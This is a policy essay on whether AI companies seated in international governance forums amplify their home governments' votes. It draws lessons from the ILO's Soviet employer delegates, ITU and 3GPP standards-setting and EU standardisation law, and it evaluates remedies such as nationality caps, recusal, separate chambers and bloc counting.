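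Foreign investors can object when a government's demands cost them money, but they cannot veto an order, as Meta found with Manus. Foreign ties can also expose a company to a second government without freeing it from the first. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, Farrell and Newman, 2020) begins with TikTok, whose Chinese ownership drew the attention of the American committee that reviews foreign investments. In August 2020 Beijing added recommendation algorithms to its export-control list, which gave it, too, a say over any sale of the app.

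A foreign government can sometimes be more dangerous to a company than its own. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, and within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations. To get the ban lifted, it paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its board. Although the Chinese state held a large stake in ZTE, the company depended so heavily on American parts that Washington could force out its leaders. Delegates who suspect ZTE of speaking for Beijing should also consider what it might say if Washington threatened it again.

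A company gains some independence when two governments make opposite demands, because it can tell each that the other's law prevents it from complying. This works only if it can afford to lose one of the two markets. The location of the company's headquarters matters less than whether its home state has power over its founders, engineers, chips and main customers.

Engineers are the easiest of these to move, and they can also put pressure on a company. Reis (2025) recalls in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that Google's employees pushed it in 2018 to withdraw from Project Maven, a US defence department AI programme. Skilled staff with other job offers can make it harder for a company to obey a government. But Chinese engineers who need permission to travel have fewer such offers, and Reis cites signs that American staff now resist military work less than they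 did.

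## How the International Labour Organization and telecoms bodies handled the problem

International bodies had to judge whether private delegates were independent of their governments long before AI companies had seats. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which writes treaties on working conditions, has let employers and workers vote since 1919. In telecoms, companies help write technical standards, and they cast nearly all the votes in the body that develops the 5G standard.

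### Four delegates from every country

Each ILO member state can send two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference, and each delegate votes individually. La Hovary (2015) notes that many writers have called this arrangement "revolutionary" because employers and workers take part in everything the organisation does, from negotiating labour treaties to supervising them.

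Every ILO member has four delegates, each with one vote. A government can rely on only two of those votes if the country's employers and unions are independent, but on all four if it controls every delegate. The two extra votes add power in the same way as the votes of obedient companies in the earlier calculation. Since the number of delegates is fixed, though, a state cannot gain votes merely by having more large firms than its neighbours.

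The ILO's constitution requires governments to choose their employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations, "if such organizations exist". In the United States these are the US Council for International Business and the union federation AFL-CIO, according to the Heritage Foundation's *International Labor Organization*. If a government sends only one of the two delegates, that delegate may speak but not vote. The drafters wanted this rule to encourage complete delegations, but it also gave countries without private employers a reason to appoint an employer delegate anyway.

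### The first Soviet employers

The Soviet Union joined the ILO in 1934. It sent only a government delegate in 1935 and added a worker delegate in June 1936. That October, at a conference on shipping, it also sent an employer delegate, Alfred Kaulin, who ran a department of the government's commissariat for water transport. Windmuller reconstructs the resulting dispute from the organisation's minutes in *Soviet Employers in the ILO*. The shipowners wrote that Moscow had apparently nominated Kaulin without consulting any employers, and that such nominations "would give an undue preponderance of votes to certain Governments". Critics of corporate seats in AI forums now make much the same complaint.

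The ILO's secretariat sided with the Soviet Union. It argued that any person or state that provides work is an employer, and that the officials who run state enterprises are distinct from the government. The employers' spokesman, H. C. Oersted of Denmark, called this "a subtle and interesting distinction" and rejected it. He pointed out that the British proposals of 1919 had used the term "non-Government" delegates, which he thought could only mean people independent of the government. Oersted was probably right about what the founders intended, but there was little support for his position in the text because they had never defined an employer.

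The employers had also weakened their own case. From 1923 the workers' group had objected at every conference to the worker delegates from Fascist Italy, where the government controlled the unions. Each time, employers and governments defeated the objection, arguing that Italy had no other unions to consult. In 1932 Léon Jouhaux, the French union leader who spoke for the workers, said he hoped the Soviet Union would one day send its factory directors, so that when the employers objected, the workers could treat them the same way.

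In 1937 the Soviet employers' representative was Nicolas Andreev, the director of a Moscow textile factory. The employers wanted the Permanent Court of International Justice to rule on whether his appointment was valid. In January 1938 a committee of five government, five employer and five worker members voted eight to seven against referring the question to the court. All five government members and three of the workers voted against referral, while the five employers and the other two workers voted for it. The ILO's executive, the Governing Body, confirmed the refusal by 20 votes to 8.

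Windmuller attributes the governments' votes to the threat of war. Germany had left the ILO, Italy had just announced that it would leave, and few governments wanted to offend a possible ally over one delegate's credentials. The Soviet Union had already stopped attending, and the League of Nations expelled it in December 1939. AI forum organisers who had worked for months to get DeepSeek or OpenAI to attend could be similarly reluctant to ask who had instructed the company's executive.

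### The McNair report and the compromise

The dispute revived before the Soviet Union returned in 1954. The International Organisation of Employers' *Cold-war politics* describes a 1953 complaint about Czechoslovakia's employer delegate, whose credentials listed him as an "official of the Ministry of Heavy Engineering". The employers then challenged the employer delegates of the Soviet Union and its allies but could not get them excluded.

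The credentials procedure made it very difficult to exclude a delegate. A challenge goes first to a committee of three, with one member each from the governments, employers and workers. Under rules that the ILO adopted in 1952, the matter ends there if all three consider the challenge inadmissible. If they disagree, the full conference decides, and it can exclude a delegate only by two-thirds of the votes cast. When all delegations are complete, governments hold half the votes and the employers and workers a quarter each. Employers and workers voting together would therefore need a third of the government delegates, and employers alone would need about 56 per cent of the remaining votes. A rule from 1932 also barred new objections based on facts that the conference had already considered and dismissed.

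In 1955 the Governing Body asked three outsiders to report on how free employers' and workers' organisations were from government control. Lord McNair, a British judge and former president of the International Court of Justice, chaired the committee. It reported in 1956 that managers in the Soviet Union and its allies carried out the state's plans, and that the Communist Party directed the unions. It also described government influence over unions and employers in some non-communist countries. The committee's task was to establish facts, not to decide who should lose a seat, so its report gave the employers better evidence without adding to their votes.

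The employers did have one power of their own, because each group chooses its own members for the committees, where much of the conference's work takes place. They used it to keep the communist countries' managers out of voting seats on the committees. In 1959 the conference adopted a compromise proposed by a committee under Roberto Ago, an Italian professor of international law. A delegate whose group had passed him over could appeal to an independent board, which could give a limited number of such delegates a vote in the committees. The Soviet managers kept their votes in the full conference, and the employers' group went on choosing its own leaders and spokesmen.

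The compromise limited what a controlled delegate could do but left open whether he was an employer. This may be the most useful lesson for an AI forum, whose members might agree to keep a company from chairing a working group or speaking for industry as a whole even if they cannot agree on whether it is independent.

### The American withdrawal

American unions and employers remained unhappy with the ILO. In 1970 its new director-general, Wilfred Jenks, appointed a Soviet official as one of his deputies. That July, George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, and Ed Neilan, the American employer delegate, were among the witnesses when a House subcommittee discussed the ILO's funding (U.S. House of Representatives, *Departments of State, Justice, and Commerce, the Judiciary, and Related Agencies Appropriations*, 1970). Congress then withheld part of the American contribution.

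In November 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal from the ILO. His letter complained of the erosion of independent representation for workers and employers, selective concern for human rights, disregard of due process and the growing role of politics in the organisation. Five months earlier, the ILO's conference had admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer, and the American workers' delegation had walked out. The United States, which funded a quarter of the ILO's budget, left in November 1977 and returned in February 1980. When it returned, President Carter said that the ILO had, among other things, done more to protect the independence of employers and workers.

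The controlled delegates were therefore one cause of the withdrawal, but probably not the decisive one. The United States had tolerated them for more than twenty years before it gave notice, and they still had their seats when it returned. A member that provides a quarter of the budget can leave to get concessions it could not win in a vote. Washington or Beijing could put similar pressure on an AI forum that needed American or Chinese companies, computing power or money.

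The question of independence remains. China's worker delegates come from the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which is under Communist Party leadership and is the only union federation that Chinese law allows. The argument that once protected Italy's delegates, that Italy had no other union to consult, would also protect China's. According to *Who Decides?* (2019), China, Russia and the United States are among the ten states with permanent government seats on the Governing Body. But no government can appoint the Governing Body's employer and worker members, because each group's delegates elect their own.

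### Whether ILO delegates vote with their governments

The ILO lets private delegates vote, so researchers can compare those delegates' votes with their governments' votes. Koenig-Archibugi's *Nongovernmental voters in international organizations* examines the choices of individual delegates in 159 votes between 1966 and 2006. It compares how often delegates from the same country voted alike with how often workers, employers or governments voted alike across countries.

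The workers were very cohesive and usually more united than national delegations, while employers were divided more often. Delegations from democracies were less united than others, after allowing for other political and economic differences between countries. In votes on new labour treaties, most of the opposition has come from employers, which means that many employers must have voted against governments that supported the treaty.

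This is the best available evidence on how private voters vote in an international body, and it counts against the assumption that they simply follow their home state. It also supports the critics on one point, since delegations from less democratic countries voted together more. But both results measure agreement, not the copying rate.

AI companies differ from ILO delegates in ways that could change the result. ILO workers have a common opponent in the employers and strong international federations, which help unite them across borders, whereas OpenAI and DeepSeek are competitors. An ILO employer also speaks for a national association with many members, while a company in an AI forum normally speaks for itself, so a government that wants to influence it has to persuade only one set of managers. Every country has employers and workers, but few have a leading AI company, so copying the ILO's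 four seats would leave most AI delegations incomplete.

### How companies join the International Telecommunication Union

Companies can join the ITU, the UN agency behind the AI for Good Global Commission, as *sector members*. They pay a yearly fee and take part in one or more of its three branches (radio, standards and development). They can submit proposals, edit drafts and chair technical groups.

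A company normally needs its home state's approval to join the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The government may forward the application, or it may allow its companies to apply directly to the secretary-general. The ITU's convention lets the home state end the company's membership where appropriate. The company therefore holds a seat in its own name but may depend on its government to keep it.

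Only states vote on the International Telecommunication Union's (ITU) treaties, budget and leadership. Technical standards, which the ITU calls recommendations, usually pass by agreement among governments and companies. If they can't agree, only government objections can stop a standard. Subjects with consequences for regulation go through a stricter procedure in which governments decide. A state therefore cannot get a second vote through a company, although it can get a second proposal, a second speaker or a sympathetic chair.

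In 2019 Huawei, Chinese network operators and China's industry ministry jointly proposed a plan to the ITU called New IP, which would have redesigned some of the internet's basic rules. Because they presented it together, delegates knew that the company and the state were cooperating. Western governments and many internet engineers opposed the plan, and the ITU did not adopt it. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) covers New IP alongside a proposed ITU standard for facial recognition.

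AI forums could easily adopt the ITU's separation of speaking from voting, and most already work that way. The ITU's approval rule, however, would make double representation worse. Under such a rule, the Trump administration could have tried to end Anthropic's membership during their dispute in early 2026, and Beijing could decide whether DeepSeek had a seat without restricting anyone's travel. Any company that wanted to keep its seat would have a reason to avoid contradicting its government in the forum.

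### Company votes in the 5G standards body

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the technical standards for mobile networks, including 5G. Seven standards organisations from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India run it as partners. A company that joins one of them can take part in 3GPP in its own name. The Chinese partner, the China Communications Standards Association, works under the guidance of the industry ministry.

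According to a 3GPP voting list (2021), a member gets the right to vote in a working group by attending its meetings. The listed meetings were in Athens, Xi'an, Reno, Ljubljana and Chongqing, so companies that can afford to send engineers around the world have an advantage in gaining voting rights. If Beijing's travel limits applied to telecoms engineers, Chinese companies could lose voting rights.

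Members decide almost everything by consensus. If they do vote, a proposal needs 71 per cent, so slightly more than 29 per cent can block it. In 2018 a Chinese trade publication put the Chinese share of voting power at over 23 per cent, as CircleID (2018) reported. A united Chinese bloc of that size could not block a proposal alone, but if everyone voted, any proposal it opposed would need about 92 per cent of the remaining votes. The high threshold makes it hard for one country's companies to force a standard through, but it gives a large bloc considerable power to obstruct.

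Large companies can also have more than one seat. Huawei and its chip subsidiary HiSilicon appear separately among the supporters of 3GPP proposals. An AI forum with the same rule would have to decide whether Google and Google DeepMind, which were separate guests at Bletchley Park, count as one member or two.

### The choice of codes in 2016

Radio noise damages some of the data a phone receives. An *error-correcting code* adds extra bits to each message so that the phone can recover the damaged parts. In 2016 3GPP had to choose codes for 5G, and companies with patents on the chosen codes could collect royalties.

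There were three candidates. Turbo codes were already in use in 3G and 4G. Robert Gallager of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had invented low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes around 1960, and Qualcomm was among their main supporters. The Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had published polar codes in 2009, and Huawei had invested heavily in them.

At a meeting in Gothenburg in August 2016, groups of companies put forward rival proposals. The table lists some of the supporters of each.

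| Code | Chinese supporters | Other supporters |
|---|---|---|
| LDPC | Beijing Xinwei, OPPO, Potevio, Vivo, Xiaomi | Reliance Jio, Sony, Tejas Networks |
| Polar | Huawei, HiSilicon, China Mobile, China Unicom, Spreadtrum | Deutsche Telekom, Telecom Italia, Vodafone |
| Turbo, for slower connections | CATT, a state-owned research academy | Ericsson, LG, NEC |

Chinese companies were divided among the three codes. Of the state-owned ones, China Mobile and China Unicom supported polar, CATT supported turbo and Potevio supported LDPC. If Beijing wanted them all to support Huawei at this stage, it failed. European operators backed Huawei's code, presumably because they thought it would suit their networks or wanted more competition among suppliers.

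LDPC was already ahead by the end of the meeting. The chairman's notes encouraged companies to provide remaining details for the next round, "especially focusing on LDPC" (quoted in AccelerComm, Ericsson, Orange, IMT, LG, NEC and Sony's *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016)). At the next meeting, in Lisbon in October, the members chose LDPC for large blocks of data at around three in the morning. In Reno in November, they chose LDPC for smaller data blocks too, and polar codes for control signals, the short messages that tell a phone when and how to transmit. Signals Research Group, an analyst firm that attended, called the result "an agreement of sorts" in *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016).

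The division made technical sense, because LDPC codes work well at high speeds and polar codes work well for short messages. It also gave each camp part of what it wanted. In *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, the blogger 阿米尔C lists ZTE, China Mobile, China Telecom, OPPO and Xiaomi among the companies that supported Huawei's successful proposal in Reno. OPPO and Xiaomi had backed LDPC in Gothenburg. They may have come under pressure to change sides, but the question had also changed, and a company could consistently prefer LDPC for data and polar for control signals.

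### The backlash against Lenovo

The Chinese computer and phone maker Lenovo supported LDPC in Lisbon and Huawei's polar code in Reno. Few people outside the industry noticed until the spring of 2018. The US government had just cut ZTE off from American suppliers, and Chinese internet users began accusing Lenovo of keeping Huawei from winning the more valuable part of the standard.

According to China Policy's *global 5G standards*, Lenovo vice president Huang Ying defended the Lisbon vote by saying that LDPC was the more established technology, that many other Chinese companies had also supported it, and that such debates were mainly about technology and company interests. His defence is stronger because, with a 71 per cent threshold, Lenovo's vote could hardly have changed the outcome.

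Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, gave a more political answer. After speaking to Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, he wrote that the two agreed "that Chinese companies should be united" and should not let outsiders provoke them. Lenovo had voted for polar codes in November 2016, about eighteen months before the outcry, so the outcry cannot explain that vote. A speaker at an event described by Defense One (2021) later got this order wrong, saying that Lenovo voted for Qualcomm's proposal, "soon" faced a backlash and then changed its vote.

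No public evidence shows that officials organised the campaign or told Lenovo how to reply. The pressure came from customers and the press, who punished Lenovo for letting down Huawei, not for disobeying an order. In the voting model, Lenovo's copying rate might still rise afterwards, because companies knew the public expected them to support the national champion. A formal guarantee against government interference would not have protected Lenovo. An American AI company that supported a Chinese proposal in a mixed forum would probably face similar pressure from Congress and the American press.

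Small countries need a published record of each company's vote to see whether companies follow their home states, but the same record makes it easier for nationalist campaigns to punish a company that does not. The ILO also publishes how delegates vote on labour treaties, but an employer delegate who votes on behalf of an association of thousands of firms has fewer customers to lose than a phone maker does.

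### Whether Chinese companies vote together

American politicians have accused Chinese participants of voting as a bloc. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, describes this accusation as alarming, along with complaints about the growing number of Chinese people in leadership posts (ITIF 2021). Bloc voting is hard to measure directly because 3GPP seldom votes, so researchers have to count proposals, signatures and chairs instead.

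SESEC found that Chinese participants held 17 per cent of 3GPP's chair and vice-chair positions in 2012, 19 per cent in 2017 and 36 per cent in 2021. The South Korean company Samsung held the most of any company in 2021, with seven, while Huawei had six and China Mobile, Ericsson and Qualcomm had four each. Huawei contributed the most 5G proposals. A company that invests heavily in a technology would send more engineers and win more posts even without state help, so these figures measure Chinese influence but not coordination.

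The signatures from 2016 are better evidence. Chinese companies were on three sides of an important question in August, and many of them backed Huawei in November, so they did not always act as a bloc that year. But this was one technical dispute, and it took place before American sanctions on ZTE and Huawei gave Chinese companies more reason to act together, so it doesn't establish what they would do now.

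American policy also made some American companies quieter in standards bodies. After the US government restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019, some American engineers were unsure whether they could legally discuss technology in meetings that Huawei attended. Their companies spoke less for about a year, while Huawei continued to speak, until the Commerce Department issued a rule in June 2020 that let them share technology for standards work. The department's licensing powers over AI models could have the same effect on American companies in a technical working group on AI testing.

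3GPP works partly because engineers can test a code, and because every manufacturer loses if phones and networks cannot communicate. An AI forum could use 3GPP's methods for narrow questions, such as the format of an incident report or how to measure a model's error rate. The methods would work less well for deciding how much risk is acceptable, which no experiment can settle. 3GPP also has hundreds of members, while most AI forums have a few dozen at most, so one country's companies can more easily reach a blocking minority in an AI forum.

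### Europe takes back the final decision

The European Union went further than the ITU or 3GPP and removed companies from certain decisions. The European Commission often asks one of three organisations, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, to write standards that support EU law. A product that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. National standards bodies already dominated decisions in CEN and CENELEC, but companies are members of ETSI, and larger companies get more votes. In 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than bodies representing whole groups of stakeholders.

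The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) responded by reserving three kinds of decision for representatives of national standards bodies:

- whether to accept or refuse a request from the Commission
- whether to start new work that the request needs
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard

The rule has applied since 9 July 2023. It covers only standards that the Commission requests, and companies may still draft them, comment on them and argue for changes. Standards bodies from outside the European Economic Area may also take part, but they cannot block a decision that those from inside it support. CEN-CENELEC (2023) announced that their technical boards had agreed unanimously on how to apply the rule.

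The rule has a clear advantage over a credentials check in dealing with double representation. No company votes on the reserved decisions, so nobody has to prove that Huawei obeys Beijing or that Microsoft obeys Washington. European companies such as Ericsson and Nokia lose that vote too, so the rule does not single out companies by nationality. But the lawmakers' stated purpose was to protect the EU's "interests, policy objectives and values", and an AI forum with members from every continent has no comparable set of agreed aims.

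The Commission can also enforce the rule, because it may send requests only to organisations that follow it. If ETSI had refused, it would have lost a valuable role in EU law. Most AI forums have nothing similar to withhold from companies.

Companies can also influence national bodies. In 2007 Sweden's standards institute voted on whether Microsoft's document format should become an international standard. More than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee shortly before the vote, and Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support in connection with it. The institute annulled the result because one participant had voted more than once. A multinational can try to influence many national committees, so taking away its own vote may shift the contest to those committees, where fewer outsiders are watching.

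Drafting also remains a weak point in the standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the EU's AI Act. Their national members have the final vote, but the drafters settle most of the text beforehand, as with the international accounting standards. Transparency is still in dispute, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows.

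In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation law that would repeal the 2012 regulation containing the reserved decisions (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Those decisions will stay reserved only if the new law includes them. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, and to let other standards organisations contribute to urgent or highly specialised work. It also wants stronger duties to include small businesses, civil society, academics and public authorities. Large companies could gain new ways to influence drafts through the other organisations, but could also face more opposition from the wider range of participants. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the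 text.

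## Rules that could limit double representation

A forum can limit the extra influence a company's seat may give its home state without first proving that the company obeys that state. For example, it can cap the number of seats per country or let companies speak but not vote. Other international bodies already use most of the rules below, and governments and companies have found ways around several of them.

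### Caps by nationality

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member panel of experts to assess research on AI. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

The cap held American and Chinese citizens to two places each, but citizens of other countries who work for American companies also got places. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists a Microsoft employee from Ethiopia, a Google DeepMind employee from France, a research director at Meta from Germany and Salesforce's chief scientist from Italy. None of the four counts towards the American limit, and since they have different employers, they don't reach the limit on affiliation either. Both American citizens are university professors. By a rough count, eleven of the 40 members work for American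 companies or universities, including the co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who teaches at Columbia. No current employee of a Chinese AI company is on the list, though one Chinese member, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud business.

A forum that seats companies could avoid double representation by counting each one under its parent company's home state, regardless of its representative's nationality. That rule would be a mistake for a panel of experts. The Ethiopian member, for example, runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya and may well know more about African needs than anyone at the company's headquarters.

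The next table shows what a limit of two companies per home state would have done at three of the forums counted earlier.

| Forum | Companies | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, February 2025 | 20 → 10 | 11 (55%) → 2 (20%) | 3 (15%) → 2 (20%) |
| AI for Good Global Commission | 27 → 17 | 12 (44%) → 2 (12%) | 1 (4%) → 1 (6%) |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 → 8 | 4 (40%) → 2 (25%) | 0 → 0 |

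If the AI for Good Global Commission voted by majority, the cap would cut the chance that a united American bloc would decide the result from about 96 per cent to about 27 per cent.

Of the 22 places the cap would remove, 21 are American, so American diplomats could fairly complain that the rule was aimed at them despite its neutral wording. The best reply is that states already accept this kind of equality among themselves, since Iceland and India each have one vote in the General Assembly. But the complaint has some merit where a forum exists more to gather knowledge than to obtain consent. On the Commission, for example, the cap would exclude at least four of the six American companies best known for models, chips or cloud computing.

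Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* raises the same objection to the UN panel's cap, warning that it may exclude world-class talent. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so the panel had plenty of candidates, but that doesn't show whether the cap kept out better ones. A forum could reduce any loss of talent by capping only decision-making seats and letting any company give evidence.

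A cap on signatures makes little sense. A company that signs the Seoul commitments makes a promise about its own models, so turning away nine American signers would have meant nine fewer promises.

Somebody must also choose the two companies. If the home government chooses, it will probably pick the ones it trusts, and the cap will make double representation worse. If the companies elect their own representatives, the largest will probably win. A draw among qualified companies, with regular rotation, would be harder for the government or the largest companies to control.

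Companies that lose a seat may leave the forum and deal with governments directly. How likely this is depends on what the forum controls. The World Health Organization (WHO) faced a similar risk when developing countries campaigned for strict rules on its dealings with private bodies. As Daugirdas notes, the Gates Foundation had by 2012 become the WHO's second-largest contributor, after the United States. The rules passed in 2016, and the foundation remained one of the WHO's largest funders. An AI company has less reason to stay in a forum that only issues declarations, so such a forum may have to accept more American companies than critics would like.

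### Personal capacity, disclosure and recusal

Members of the UN panel serve in their personal capacity, speaking for themselves and not for an employer or a government. The researcher from Meta cannot commit the company to anything, and Meta has no right to instruct him. The rule therefore removes the formal link to a company that would make his seat a corporate one. But it doesn't change who pays members' salaries or who can stop them from travelling.

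Ukraine raised this difficulty when the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, Ukraine's delegate had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, who, like everyone else on the list, was to serve in a personal capacity. The delegate cited the expert's links to Russian institutions and his management post at a leading state-owned bank.

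The resolution tries to deal with such ties by requiring candidates to declare financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and to keep the declaration up to date after appointment. It doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found no individual declarations in the panel's first report. The report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture, but they want the panel to publish every member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts. The UN's climate panel keeps such forms confidential and has a standing committee review them.

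Governments were partly responsible for this gap. Oweke recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, which left the panel to write its own procedures. Developing countries wanted governments to have more say over the panel, but richer countries fiercely opposed this. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones.

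A useful declaration for a corporate seat would cover the state's shares in the company, its right to appoint directors, government contracts and loans, and any official post the representative holds. American companies would have to list their Pentagon agreements, and a Meta or OpenAI executive with an Army commission would have to disclose the commission. ZTE would report its state shareholders, and Zhipu the city funds that invested in it.

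Such a form would probably overstate American companies' dependence on their government relative to that of Chinese companies. Washington exerts influence largely through contracts and licences, which are documented. Chinese officials can influence a company by telephone without leaving a record, and China's intelligence law obliges companies to keep some kinds of help secret. American companies also do secret government work. A forum could ask about legal duties as well as transactions, and have each company name the laws under which its government could require information or cooperation from it.

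Disclosing a conflict of interest changes little unless it has consequences, so Tucker and colleagues also ask for a conflict-of-interest committee and *recusal* rules, under which members sit out decisions in which they have a stake. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), a Geneva body that oversees private security companies, requires its board, in its *Articles of Association*, to adopt rules on disclosing conflicts and on recusal.

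Recusal works best for narrow questions. If a forum investigated an incident at OpenAI, OpenAI could leave the room. But a common test for dangerous models affects every developer in the forum, so a strict recusal rule would exclude all of them from the decision, while a lenient one would let them all stay. Neither rule would address a company that supports its government out of loyalty or fear, since that company may have no financial stake in the decision.

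### Challenging a representative

A challenge lets members object to a particular person or company, but it can be useless if they have to vote on all the candidates together, as they did when the UN appointed its panel. The United States asked for a recorded vote because it objected to the panel as a "significant overreach" of the UN's powers. The Assembly then approved all 40 names in a single vote, 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Ukraine objected to one man but could not vote against him without voting against the other 39, so it abstained.

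Voting on each name would solve that problem, but Washington could try to remove ZTE and Beijing could try to remove Anthropic, each with the help of its allies. The International Labour Organization's experience suggests that votes could also exclude too few delegates, since its two-thirds threshold made it almost impossible to exclude controlled ones.

A small independent board could hear challenges on grounds published in advance, such as a false declaration or proof that a government had written a company's statement. Its members would need some protection from the US and Chinese governments. The board would probably uphold few challenges, because most evidence that a government has instructed a company is private, but the possibility of a challenge would give companies a reason to fill in their declarations honestly.

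### Speaking without voting

Companies take part in the meetings of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings", and must take other participants' contributions into account. American and Chinese companies can therefore argue for a text, but only states can agree to it.

This rule fully prevents extra votes, but it changes much less at forums where nobody votes. The consultations before the first Dialogue suggest that companies still fill the agenda. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group of participants whose top priority was help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment, while most other groups put safety first. If a meeting gave most of its time to companies and campaigners, participants would hear less about what governments wanted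 most.

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want technology companies to take part because they control most of the advanced systems. They also warn that smaller states may end up negotiating with firms as well as with other governments. A speaking limit that each country shares with its companies would help. The United States could divide its minutes between its delegate and its companies, or give them all to one speaker. Organisers could also publish who proposed each change to a draft. A company can get round both rules by giving its wording to a friendly government to present as its own. Governments may do this openly and for good reasons, so publishing the proposers would at best show who had asked for each change.

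### Separate chambers

Counting companies' votes separately from states' votes would also stop companies from adding to their home state's vote. Under a two-chamber rule, a decision needs both a majority of the states and a majority of the companies, so companies can't outvote the states, however many companies there are.

The rule protects states from having a decision forced on them, but it also lets companies block one. Suppose six of the ten company seats are American. A majority is six, so the American companies can approve a proposal in the company chamber without any other company's vote, or defeat it by voting no together, whatever the states want. Even five companies could block a proposal, because the other five could not make a majority. If the six American companies followed their government's instructions, the United States would have a veto over the whole forum, even if its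 government had only one vote among the states or did not attend.

The arithmetic used earlier shows that this reduces the influence of the other states and companies. If the first chamber has nine states and the six companies always vote as state A does, A's side decides 64 per cent of votes. Each of the other eight states decides 14 per cent, half of what it would decide if there were no companies, and the other four companies decide none.

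Putting all 19 seats in one chamber would raise the figure for A's side even further, to 96 per cent. But ten of the other 12 members could outvote it by voting together, as determined delegations sometimes do. Even all 12 voting together could not overcome a veto in a separate chamber.

Giving China as many company seats as the United States would not help other countries. With five American and five Chinese companies, each group could block any decision, and other countries would have no company seats. A cap of two companies per home state would work better, since companies from at least three countries would have to combine to block a decision.

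ICoCA has grouped its members into three pillars, for companies, governments and civil society. Most decisions of the full membership need a majority in each pillar. The board has four directors from each pillar, and its decisions need eight of the twelve votes, including at least two from each pillar.

The four industry directors on ICoCA's board each represent a different region: Africa; the Americas; Europe; or the Middle East, Asia and Australia. ICoCA lists a US State Department lawyer as a government director and an adviser at SOC, a contractor to the US government, as the industry director for the Americas. The United States therefore has both a government seat and a company seat, the combination that worries critics of AI forums. Even if these two directors always voted together, they could not block a decision alone, because that takes three directors from one pillar or five from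 the whole board.

Regional seats would suit AI less well, because Africa and Latin America have few leading developers. But those regions could choose companies that use AI, as the AI for Good Global Commission has done with MTN.

A company might also evade the limit by funding a non-profit and sending it to the civil-society chamber. ICoCA guards against this by checking such groups' funding and working relationships to see whether they are independent of the other pillars. Under that test, Cohere's research arm would probably not have qualified as civil society at Bletchley Park.

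The Global Fund (2022), which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, denies its company seat a veto by placing it in a voting group with governments. Its board has two voting groups of ten. One consists of eight donors, a private foundation and one private-sector representative, and the other of seven developing countries and three non-governmental organisations. If members cannot agree, a motion needs two-thirds of those present in each group. When everyone attends, blocking a motion therefore takes four votes in either group, so one company cannot do it alone. A country that held a donor seat and also controlled the foundation and the company would still be one vote short.

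### Counting a country once

The most direct remedy would treat a state and its companies as one bloc with one vote. In the forum with nine states and two obedient companies, this would reduce state A's voting power from 71 per cent to the 27 per cent it had before the companies joined. On the AI for Good Global Commission, twelve American companies would share one vote, and ZTE would keep one for China.

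No AI forum seems to count this way, but the idea has precedents. The American senators who objected to the British Empire's six votes in the League of Nations wanted something similar. At the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the European Union is a member alongside its own member states. On each question, either the Union votes for them or they vote for themselves, so no state is counted twice.

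Unlike European governments, OpenAI and the US government have not agreed on who speaks for whom. When Sam Altman asked the Security Council for common standards that his government opposed, a bloc rule would have required a way to choose between their positions. If the government cast the joint vote, the companies would have to follow its position, which is the obedience the rule was meant to guard against. If the government and three companies had a quarter of a vote each, the companies could outvote their own government, and few governments would join on those terms.

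Bloc counting also requires knowing which state a company belongs to, which can be unclear. Manus, for example, was formally a Singapore company when Beijing barred its founders from leaving China. A company that wanted its own vote could move its headquarters to a country without one, and the forum would have to decide whether to keep counting the company with its original country.

The idea is more useful in forums that don't hold votes. A meeting's summary could list the countries that supported a proposal, with each company named under its home country. Support from three American companies and the US government would then appear as support from one country, and readers could see any disagreement among them. The same would apply to ZTE and the Chinese government.

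### Excluding an industry

Governments can also keep companies out altogether. The closest example is the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO FCTC), a treaty in force since 2005. Its Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The WHO FCTC's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* (2008), adopted by the treaty's members, advise governments not to put industry employees on their delegations and to treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other.

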